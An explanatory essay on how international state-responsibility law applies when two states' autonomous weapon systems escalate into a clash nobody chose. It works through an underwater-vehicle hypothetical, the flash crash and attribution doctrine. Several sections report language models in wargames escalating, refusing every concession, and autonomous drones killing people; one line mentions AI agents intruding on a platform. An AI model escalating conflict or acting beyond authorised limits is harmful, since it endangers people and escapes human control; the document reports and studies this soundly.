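# Who is responsible when interacting AI systems start a conflict nobody chose

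## How the law makes states answer for harm, and the example used throughout

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking its obligations and what it then owes the states it has wronged. Courts and arbitrators developed it through cases about human conduct, such as a government refusing a ship passage through a canal or keeping quiet about mines off its coast. Armed forces now also use autonomous systems, which are machines that, once switched on, can choose a course of action, and sometimes a target, without further human decisions. If two states' systems meet and misread each other, they may exchange fire or hit a third state's ship, even though nobody on either side decided to fight. The ordinary rules of state responsibility apply to such an incident, but lawyers disagree about how well they fit.

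The following case comes from the small legal literature on machines that act in self-defence. States A and B have each put a fleet of armed unmanned underwater vehicles to sea. Each state built and trained its fleet in isolation from the other's.

1. A's vehicles detect B's vehicles just outside A's territorial sea, the coastal belt of up to 12 nautical miles over which a state is sovereign. They move slowly closer and use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, to gather information on the strangers' electronic signatures and weapons.
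2. B has trained its vehicles to jam any adversary's active sonar with noise of their own, and they jam it.
3. A has trained its vehicles to treat acoustic jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near its source. They fire.
4. B has built its vehicles to defend themselves against any object that shoots in their direction. They launch missiles at each of A's vehicles and sink them.

Nobody was aboard, so nobody died. Nothing malfunctioned, and each fleet behaved as it had been trained to. Both states had tested their systems in operating conditions they believed were reasonable, but neither had expected its vehicles to meet another unmanned system. A will complain that B destroyed its fleet over a few shots that hit nothing, and B will reply that A's vehicles approached, probed and shot first.

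### The order of the questions

The rules for sorting out such a dispute are in the 59 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, or ILC Articles. They come from the International Law Commission, a body of jurists whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law, and International Law Commission (2001) includes a long commentary on them. Article 1 sets out the basic principle that a state is responsible under international law for its internationally wrongful acts. In 2022 the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons affirmed that this principle covers those weapons, according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog. But the principle applies only if there was a wrongful act, and A and B will argue about whether there was one.

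Article 2 defines an internationally wrongful act as an action or omission that is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of the state's international obligations. A tribunal hearing A's complaint would therefore begin with attribution, the legal step that makes an act count as the state's own. Identifying the source, meaning whose vehicles physically fired, is a separate matter, and under water it may be the harder one. The International Law Commission wrote that a state "cannot act of itself", and that behind every act of a state there must be something that a person or group did or failed to do. No human chose to launch B's missiles, so attribution here needs an argument that goes beyond showing the missiles were B's.

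If the sinking was B's act, the tribunal would next ask whether it breached an obligation that B owed. B could not use its own law as a defence. In 1923, Germany argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that its neutrality orders justified its refusal to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. The court rejected this defence because Germany had promised free passage in the Treaty of Versailles. By the same reasoning, the rules of engagement that B wrote for its vehicles cannot make an act lawful if international law forbids it.

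The ILC Articles also list excuses, which they call circumstances precluding wrongfulness. These include lawful self-defence and force majeure. Force majeure is an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible for the state to comply with its obligation. The list does not include mistake of fact, which is a wrong belief about the situation, such as taking a passing ship for an attacker. Lawyers disagree about where mistake of fact belongs, if anywhere.

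If no excuse holds, Article 31 obliges the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury it caused, material or moral. The state must also stop any ongoing wrong and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not repeat it. Bérénice Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, considers this second duty particularly relevant to AI. In the example, paying A for its fleet would not change B's surviving vehicles, which presumably still carry the training that led to the sinking. These duties arise from the wrongful act itself, before anybody brings a claim.

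The same steps then apply to B's complaint about the sonar and the warning shots. Under the ILC Articles, each state is responsible for its own conduct in relation to its own obligations, and a finding against one does not clear the other.

### Rules of conduct and rules of responsibility

Bodansky and Crook's *Introduction and Overview*, which opens a symposium on the ILC Articles, uses the customary distinction between "primary" and "secondary" rules. Primary rules, such as the ban on the use of force or Germany's duty to let the *Wimbledon* pass, set out what a state must do or refrain from doing. Secondary rules, which include those on attribution, excuses and reparation, determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows from it.

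The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, so they have no rule on whether a warning shot is legal or how much testing a navy owes its neighbours. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping primary and secondary rules separate, and the International Law Commission explained that codifying the primary rules would have meant restating most of substantive international law. Part One deals with the wrongful act: attribution, breach, the cases in which one state answers for another's conduct, and the excuses. Part Two deals with the duties to stop and to repair. Part Three covers who may bring a claim and when an injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, to make the wrongdoer comply. Part Four holds general provisions.

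The same division explains why the ILC Articles set no general requirement of intent or fault. The Commission observed in its commentary on Article 2 that whether intent matters depends on the obligation. Under the Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Under other obligations, what officials knew or meant may be irrelevant, or the test may be negligence or a lack of due diligence. The Commission declined to adopt even a presumption in favor of one of these standards. It also said that whether damage is required depends on the obligation. For example, a state that has agreed by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by failing to enact it, even if no other party can show a loss.

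The primary rule therefore has to set the standard of care, which is how much effort a state must make to comply for an error not to count as a breach. Neither the B commanders' wish to avoid a fight nor the loss of A's fleet by itself determines whether B broke the rule.

Boutin goes further, treating state responsibility as objective, with no proof of intent or fault required unless a primary rule specifies intent. This matters for machines because a state whose vehicles fire in error would then be presumed to be in breach unless the rule provided otherwise. With no presumption, somebody must first interpret the particular rule, and the Commission's refusal to adopt a presumption favours this second reading. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) adds a practical argument for looking at effects instead of intentions, which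 is that algorithms are so opaque and autonomous that mental states become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to determine. This argument concerns how to read the primary rules on force, and the obvious reply is that a machine's opacity does not hide what its designers, testers and commanders knew when they sent it to sea.

States have never turned the ILC Articles into a treaty, though they debated doing so again in October and November 2025 in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted a convention for legal certainty, while others feared that negotiations would upset a careful balance. Some opponents said the ILC Articles already largely reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice.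 The United States was more reserved, and its delegate, Thornton (2025), credited the draft articles with "useful guidance" in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/159 on the subject on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*, and will return to the question of a convention in 2028.

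The lack of a treaty hardly matters for the basic principle. The Permanent Court applied that principle in 1938, long before the ILC Articles existed, and in 1990 the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* case between New Zealand and France held that a state is responsible for any violation of any of its obligations. The more detailed provisions vary more in authority, and some delegations said in 2025 that courts cite certain articles much less than others.

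### Going to war and fighting it

Two bodies of primary rules apply to the missiles. The first governs whether a state may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and the main exception is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state has that right if an armed attack occurs, and not every use of force is grave enough to count as one. Customary law also requires the defence to be necessary and proportionate.

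The other body of law is international humanitarian law, or IHL, which governs how force may be used once fighting starts. Those who fight must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction), must not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect (proportionality), and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

A state can break either body of rules while respecting the other. A state that invades a neighbour without justification violates the Charter even if it never harms a civilian, and a state that is lawfully defending itself violates IHL if it deliberately shells a hospital. In the example, the Charter determines whether B's vehicles were entitled to shoot at all, and IHL governs what they could shoot at and how. The UN expert group and much of the scholarship on autonomous weapons have concentrated on IHL. Their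 conclusions may not apply to the Charter question, because a standard that suits targeting decisions during a war may not suit a decision to fire the first shot.

### States, people and companies

State responsibility is also distinct from the criminal guilt of individuals. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, ranks three categories of violation by breadth. Internationally wrongful acts are the broadest, since they include violations of any rule that binds the state. Violations of IHL are one part of these, and war crimes are only the serious violations of IHL. A war crime also requires a guilty mind. People who develop or use an autonomous weapon could be guilty if they intend to attack protected people, or know that the weapon will cause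 excessive civilian harm. Whether recklessness is enough remains in dispute.

Nobody in the story of A and B seems to fit that description. An engineer trained A's vehicles to treat jamming as hostile, a test team left other unmanned systems out of its trials, and an officer ordered the fleet to sea, but none of them wanted or expected a battle. A criminal court would probably have no one to convict. The claim between the states does not depend on a conviction, and Boutin stresses that state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility operate side by side. State responsibility can also cover earlier failures, in development or procurement, before anyone has deployed the system.

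Companies are a third case, since the ILC Articles cover only the responsibility of states. A developer is a company that builds or supplies the AI model or the system containing it. It answers mainly under national law, for instance to its customers under contract or to injured people under the law on defective products. Its conduct counts as a state's only in particular circumstances. Two states may still have duties connected with that conduct: the deploying state, whose forces or agencies put the system into use, and the host state, on whose territory the developer or a private operator works.

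Some of those duties are duties of effort. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm. A state breaches this duty by doing too little, so harm can occur without a breach. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other states.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The injured party has to show the harm and its cause, but not carelessness. The ILC Articles create no such duty for lawful conduct. The Commission recognised that states may owe compensation for acts that international law permits, but left this to primary rules.

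An accountability gap exists when nobody can in practice use any of these routes to make a person, company or state answer for a harm. Bo and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons involve many actors, so investigators may struggle to trace a breach to one of the state's agents at a definite time and place. The opacity of AI makes investigation harder, although digital logs may make it easier.

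Two such gaps are possible after the sinking. First, the deploying states might not have to answer for the harm, either because a tribunal treats the whole exchange as a reasonable error on both sides or because no court has the power to hear A's claim, even if B is plainly in breach. Second, the developers may owe State A nothing under international law and may have little to fear from national courts. The two gaps are connected, because if B pays A and then recovers the money from the company that trained its vehicles, that developer has answered for the harm.

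## How two systems that each work as built can start a fight

None of the vehicles in the example malfunctioned, so an engineer who took one apart afterwards would find no fault. The trouble came from how the two sets of rules interacted. One system's response can trigger a response from the other, which triggers another in turn. One machine can send a signal the other cannot interpret, both sides can have the same flaw from training, and the whole exchange can be over before a person looks at a screen.

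### Response rules that feed each other

A response rule sets what a system does when it detects a given act. As the exchange escalated from sonar to missiles, each response was harsher than the act that triggered it, and the other side's system then responded to that. Engineers call this kind of loop positive feedback.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each fleet responds with a fixed multiple of the hostility it detects, 1.2 for A's fleet and 1.1 for B's. If B opens at a level of 1, A replies at 1.2 and B replies to that at 1.32, which completes a round. Each further round multiplies the level by 1.32, so it reaches about 4 after five rounds and about 16 after ten. If B's multiple were 0.8 instead, each round would multiply the level by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the conflict would slowly die out, falling to about two thirds of its starting level after ten rounds.

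The exchange grows if the product of the two multiples is above 1 and fades if it is below. A's navy could spend years testing its vehicles against targets that do not shoot back, measure their multiple of 1.2 exactly, and still not know whether an exchange would grow or fade, because that also depends on the other fleet's multiple. Testing one system alone therefore cannot reveal the danger. For a lawyer, this means that the usual evidence of care, a record of trials the system passed, may be accurate and still not show whether the two systems were safe together.

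A's navy could still have seen some of the risk in advance. Its multiple of 1.2 is a warning, because an exchange will grow with any partner whose multiple is above about 0.83, whereas a fleet with a multiple of 0.8 is safe with any partner below 1.25. A could also have run trials against a stand-in for a foreign fleet, but B presumably keeps its rules secret, so the stand-in would have been based on guesses.

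Real fleets do not escalate so smoothly. The vehicles in the example escalate in a few unequal steps, and the exchange ends because one side has been sunk.

### Signals and shared flaws

Navies have long used gestures short of an attack to warn each other off. A warning shot works because the other crew understands that the gunner missed on purpose. B's builders gave their vehicles a rule about objects that shoot in their direction but no category for warnings, so the vehicles treated A's warning shot as an attack. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. The weakness with de-escalation is more worrying, because an exchange can only escalate if machines recognize threats but not offers to stop.

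Misreading can also make a stable pair escalate. In the harmless pair, with multiples of 1.2 and 0.8, the level of hostility is multiplied by 0.96 each round, so it falls. If A's sensors overstate B's hostility by a quarter, the level is multiplied by 1.2 each round instead (0.96 × 1.25), so it rises.

A and B trained their fleets separately, yet both made the same omission because neither expected to meet another unmanned system. Developers who use similar data, simulators and ways of thinking are likely to make the same mistakes, and then neither machine's behaviour makes up for the other's error. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a possible example. Three large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots, played the leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis. The models came from rival companies and could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear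 war, including eight kinds of concession. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move any model made was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that the models may have been able to learn escalation from their training but not capitulation, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The models share this gap even though three companies developed them separately, but nobody has shown that the software in weapons has it too.

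### Reactions faster than any human review

At two seconds a round, the level in the illustration reaches sixteen times its starting value in twenty seconds. An officer who reviews the encounter after five minutes is 150 rounds late. By then the formula gives a nineteen-digit number, but both fleets would have run out of missiles long before.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) retells an episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis that shows how valuable a human pause can be. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 as a signal to surface, much like A's warning shots. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and officers aboard thought the Americans were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and authority to use them. The second-in-command,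 Vasili Arkhipov, refused consent because he did not believe the ship was under attack, and Soviet protocol did not allow the launch without him.

Some automated defences already act too fast for a person to intervene as Arkhipov did. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe power grids that may have to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. They call this difference a "governance latency gap". People make their decisions about such a system beforehand, when they approve its design and limits. The authors describe fully autonomous cyber defence, where the software freely selects its own response, as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

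Speed need not make escalation more likely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomy and nuclear risk, gives reasons why fear of losing quickly could push states to escalate sooner, but also allows that autonomous systems might give them more time. Leys argues that with the right rules autonomous weapons could prevent unintended escalation. A vehicle without a crew can risk waiting to see whether the first shot was meant to hit. In the terms of the illustration, its builders can give it a multiple below 1, although B's builders chose one above 1.

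### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving one another to a result nobody wanted comes from finance. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a joint report on the case by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund group began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, 75,000 futures on the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

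High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought the first contracts and soon began selling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts and traded nearly 140,000, over a third of the total. According to the official report, quoted in Marron's *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the selling program responded to the higher volume by placing its orders faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. The program finished in 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account. Regulators quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* described a "hot potato" effect at the worst moment, in which the high-frequency traders were passing the same positions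 among themselves.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The disorder had already spread to individual shares and funds, where over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

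Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it to compare how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices. The relationship did not change when the market fell, a finding that bears directly on machines that work as built. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Analysts have since disagreed about the big seller's part. The data firm Nanex argued that none of the seller's orders were of the kind that execute at once, but later researchers found that half of them were.

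The 2010 flash crash is a good parallel for how automated weapons could start a fight, but a poor one for how the fight would end. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could pause it for everyone, and prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m. No authority can impose even a five-second pause on two navies, and sunken vehicles would not be restored when the fighting stopped.

### What the wargames add

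Researchers have also put machines on both sides of a simulated conflict. In the wargame behind RAND's 2020 study, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players were people who chose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they sometimes changed that level to signal resolve. This is awkward because a commander who signals this way also gives up some of the control needed to limit the signal's effects.

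From 2024 on, most experiments have used language models. In one of the first, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), researchers compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The same year, Rivera and colleagues ran an experiment with no human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes their design, in which eight "nation agents", all run by one of five models, responded to each other over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions. Each simulation started from either a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model showed some initial escalation, even from the neutral start, and the pattern was not predictable. *AI Researchers Must Help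 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions remained more common and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. It also reports similar results from 2025 with 12 newer models.

Payne's 2026 tournament comes closest to the problem of the two fleets. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 329 turns, with both sides moving simultaneously on each turn. The software had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one. That model learned that the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. These accidents occurred in 86% of the matches. Payne could observe the next move after 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes even alerts and threats. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

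The public saw a different figure, the one in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The 95% refers to games in which both sides at least raised alerts or made nuclear threats, with or without using a weapon. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the study for this. That is a fair complaint about the headline, but the accidents are the interesting part for the case of the two fleets.

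These experiments don't measure the risk from weapons in service. The models were general-purpose products playing presidents, choosing from a list of moves with nothing at stake, and the control software of an underwater vehicle may have little in common with them. Their choices are also unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which researchers changed the models' decisions by rewording the prompt or running it again, and other work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. So nobody can apply the 25%, or any other figure from these games, to a real encounter. The experiments do make it hard to argue that machines escalate only when somebody has programmed them to.

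### Weapons that already select their own targets

Weapons that find targets without an operator have existed for some time. Leys describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar emissions and dives into their source, and cites a survey that counted over 280 weapon systems with some degree of autonomy. More recently, such weapons have reportedly killed people whom no operator picked out.

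In the first case, from 2024, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and described the method as launching the drones knowing that everything in the chosen area would die.

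On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think it flew without an operator. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas, and this one's group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, costing a few hundred dollars each, with terrain images for navigation and code that indicated what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. An operator apparently programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and near the end of the flight the drone selects its own target, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that this one failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.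 The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians, though its reporters photographed the computers in two others.

Both countries are testing such systems, but according to Meduza, machine vision has so far been used on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. In both of the reported cases, people had already started the war, and the machines struck people or objects rather than responding to another machine. There is no public case of two states' autonomous systems starting hostilities. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 does not qualify, because neither side was a state. A clash could have happened out of sight, especially under water, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

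### What a state could have foreseen, and from when

A lack of precedents doesn't help A and B much, because several rules of state responsibility depend on what a state knew or could have foreseen, and the record on that question is fairly long.

The earliest warnings cited here came from official bodies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the regulators' 2010 report, which warned that "interaction between automated execution programs and algorithmic trading strategies" can quickly lead to disorderly markets. The report was about finance, but it described the same mechanism. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons that, as Leys notes, warned of "unintended engagements". In 2018 China told the UN's expert group that these weapons would lower the threshold of war. Leys found that neither document, nor the papers Russia and the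 United States submitted to the same group, dealt with the law on starting a war.

In 2020 RAND published its wargame, and Leys made the connection with the crash explicit under a heading about competing algorithms and catastrophic interaction. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gave an example of unintentional escalation in which border patrol systems accidentally start firing on one another. The case of A and B is the same, except that it takes place on water. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used the term "flash war" for a spiral of automated attacks too quick for people to interrupt. By March 2024 a remedy had also been proposed. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that expert players in a wargame run by two American institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should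 adopt safety protocols for unmanned craft even if China refused to. The resulting report described the existing rules of the road at sea and in the air as inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to such craft.

A government's own directive is evidence of what that government knew, while an academic survey proves only that a navy could have found the idea if it had looked. None of these sources predicted the particular sequence of sonar, jamming, warning shots and missiles. How closely a state must foresee an event before the law holds the error against it depends on the rule in question. But the later the vehicles were deployed, the weaker the excuse that neither state expected them to meet another unmanned system. That excuse might have been believable in 2012, but after 2022 each navy would have to explain why it thought it was the only one building such a fleet.

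## Whether a machine's act counts as the state's act

To make its claim, A must first attribute the sinking of its fleet to B. B has little chance of success in arguing that its vehicles, rather than B itself, sank the fleet, because the simplest attribution rule covers navies. The rules are harder to apply when a contractor or a militia runs the machine, or when another state has tampered with it.

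### The state's own forces

Under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. An organ is any person or body with that status under the state's own law, whatever its rank or function, so a ministry, a court and the crew of a coastguard cutter all qualify. A body without that status also counts if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), applies the rule to autonomous cyber tools and finds that their autonomy makes no difference, because the officials who buy, design, program and launch a tool all belong to state organs, and what they do with it is the state's conduct.

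Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reach the same result for weapons that a military cyber command deploys. The treaty clause they propose is weaker than the rule they rely on. It would release a state from responsibility if the state proves that the system scored above a set threshold for human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. Under Article 4 such an action is still the command's own, so some states would be better off with the clause.

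Article 7 adds that a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, provided they act in an official capacity. The standard illustration is the *Caire* case of 1929. Members of Mexico's armed forces tried to extort money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman who ran a boarding house in Mexico City, and later killed him. Nobody had ordered this, but Mexico was still responsible because the men wore uniform and took him to their barracks.

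Haataja tests the rule on Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that apparently damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In this hypothetical, an official secretly alters the software to attack a nuclear plant in a third state and to disrupt an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. The official's government would struggle to disown even the second change, which has a private motive. If the code arrives through servers that experts link to a state agency, it has the same appearance of authority that uniforms and barracks gave Caire's killers.

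This problem does not arise if a vehicle fires when its builders did not expect it to. Article 7 covers people who exceed their orders, and an officer who sends a fleet to sea on the admiral's command has followed orders.

The rule may be even wider during an armed conflict. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. Gaeta (2024) reports in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that some commentators extend this responsibility to what soldiers do in a private capacity.

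### Companies with public powers and borrowed units

Article 5 covers persons and bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise elements of governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Their acts count as the state's only when they are using that authority. If a railway company has police powers, for example, its arrests are acts of the state but its ticket sales are not. Article 7 also applies, so the state is responsible even if the company exceeds its authority.

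Haataja takes an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. A government authorises a company to defend its networks by passive means only, but the company hacks back at an attacker. The hacking is the state's act because it was incidental to the defence the company was authorised to provide. In Haataja's version with autonomous software, a company with official authority launches the software against a foreign network, and it spreads to other countries and does more damage than anyone planned. All of that damage is attributable to the state. If the company had added a feature that locked civilians' files for ransom, the ransom attack would be the company's own crime.

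Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's acts count as the borrowing state's if the organ is exercising that state's governmental authority. The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the organ must work under the borrowing state's exclusive direction and control, and gives the example of a health service unit that helps another country through an epidemic.

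A navy could lend an ally some autonomous vehicles together with the team that runs them. If the team takes orders only from the ally, the ally is responsible under Article 6 for what the vehicles do. But if the lender's engineers keep revising the response rules from home, the ally's direction is no longer exclusive. Article 6 does not cover a loan of vehicles without a team, because a machine on its own is not an organ. In that case, whichever navy uses the vehicles is responsible under Article 4.

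### Private groups and the test of effective control

States are not normally responsible for the conduct of private persons. Article 8 makes an exception when they in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.

The International Court of Justice set the test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select targets and plan operations. The court held that this was not enough to make the contras' violations of humanitarian law American acts, because the contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua needed to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred.

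The court kept to this test in 2007, in the *Bosnia Genocide* case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had to show that Serbia gave instructions for, or effectively controlled, each operation in which violations occurred. General influence over the group's actions was not enough. The court found neither, but it held that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

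In the *Tadić* appeal of 1999, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control, which a state meets if it supports an armed group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers this test for armed groups that use AI weapons, because opaque algorithms and weaker human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

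Control is hard to prove, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the overall control test from *Tadić* and declined to use it to establish state responsibility. The argument also conflates control over the group with control over the machine. Article 8 requires control over what the group does. Messages, payments and target lists can prove that control, whether the group fires rifles or launches drones that pick their own targets.

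It is often easier to show that a state gave instructions than that it exercised control. The instructions can be fairly general, and the state is also responsible for acts incidental to the task. If a government instructs a company to attack another state's industrial systems and the malware spreads to a third state, the damage there is also attributable to the instructing state. But if the company uses the malware against a target of its own choosing, that attack is not attributable to the instructing state.

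Autonomy raises a problem that the contras did not. Suppose that B gives its vehicles to a militia, which puts them to sea. According to the Tallinn Manual, a state that merely supplies a group with malware does not control the operations in which the group uses it, so the sinking would seem to be the militia's act alone. Yet Haataja treats programming as control that people exercise in advance and that lasts as long as the software runs by itself. B's engineers wrote the rule that makes the vehicles return fire, so B had more influence over the details of the sinking than the United States had over most of what the contras did. But the militia chose when and where to send the vehicles, and under the existing cases that choice probably makes the sinking the militia's act.

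Finally, under Article 11 a state can take over conduct that was not its own by acknowledging and adopting it. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which militants had begun, became Iran's act once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. Approval alone is not enough, so if volunteer hackers release an autonomous program against an enemy's banks, a minister's praise does not make the attack the state's. The Tallinn experts thought that a government would adopt such an attack if it used its own cyber forces to shield the hackers from counter-operations so that the attack could continue as an act of the state.

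### Why an unplanned act is still attributable

Several lawyers agree that a state is responsible for the autonomous weapons its forces use today, but disagree about why.

Boutin starts from the Commission's point that a state acts only through people, and looks for the person whose conduct led to the violation. If a weapon acts alone once activated, an operator with seconds to press an abort button has little influence on the outcome. The people who decided to deploy it and set its limits have much more influence, and since they belong to state organs, the outcome is attributable under Article 4. Boutin sees a difficulty with a possible future machine so independent that its link to any human decision becomes too weak for this reasoning. For that case, she suggests treating the machine itself as an agent under the state's direction or control, within Article 8, but she has misgivings because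 this implies that a machine is a subject in its own right.

Gaeta objects that Boutin requires a causal link that the law of attribution does not. Roberto Ago described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality, and the Commission's commentary follows him. An act belongs to a state because a legal rule assigns it to the state. Gaeta sees a weapon, however advanced, as only a means by which its user acts, so whoever launches an attack carries it out, even if the weapon fails and hits the wrong target. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if a distant decision to deploy is a sufficient cause for today's weapons, it should also be sufficient for more independent ones.

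Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) raises the same objection about causation, but it also wrongly claims that Boutin absolves the state when the machine is fully autonomous. She proposes attributing the act to the state under Article 8 in that case, and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility.

The critics are right about the rule, but they still have to say which act they are attributing to B, because sending out a fleet is a different act from sinking one. Boutin uses causation to connect the two. Gaeta doesn't need causation, because if the weapon is only a means, the user's act already includes what the weapon did.

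Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that the commander's decision to use the weapon is enough for attribution, but she is concerned about fairness to the commander. If the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful conduct, an officer who used a complex, properly tested weapon in suitable conditions could face military justice when it malfunctions. She therefore proposes reading Article 4 as covering "organs or agents", a phrase that recurs in the Commission's commentary, and counting fully autonomous weapons as agents. For support, she cites an opinion of the International Court of Justice that defined an agent of the United Nations as, in short, "any person through whom it acts".

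Pacholska calls the proposal entirely *de lege ferenda* (about what the law should become), and Verfassungsblog finds no basis for it in rules written about human beings. The fairness problem also has a simpler solution. A court-martial can acquit the officer without defeating the claim against the state, because that claim does not depend on a conviction.

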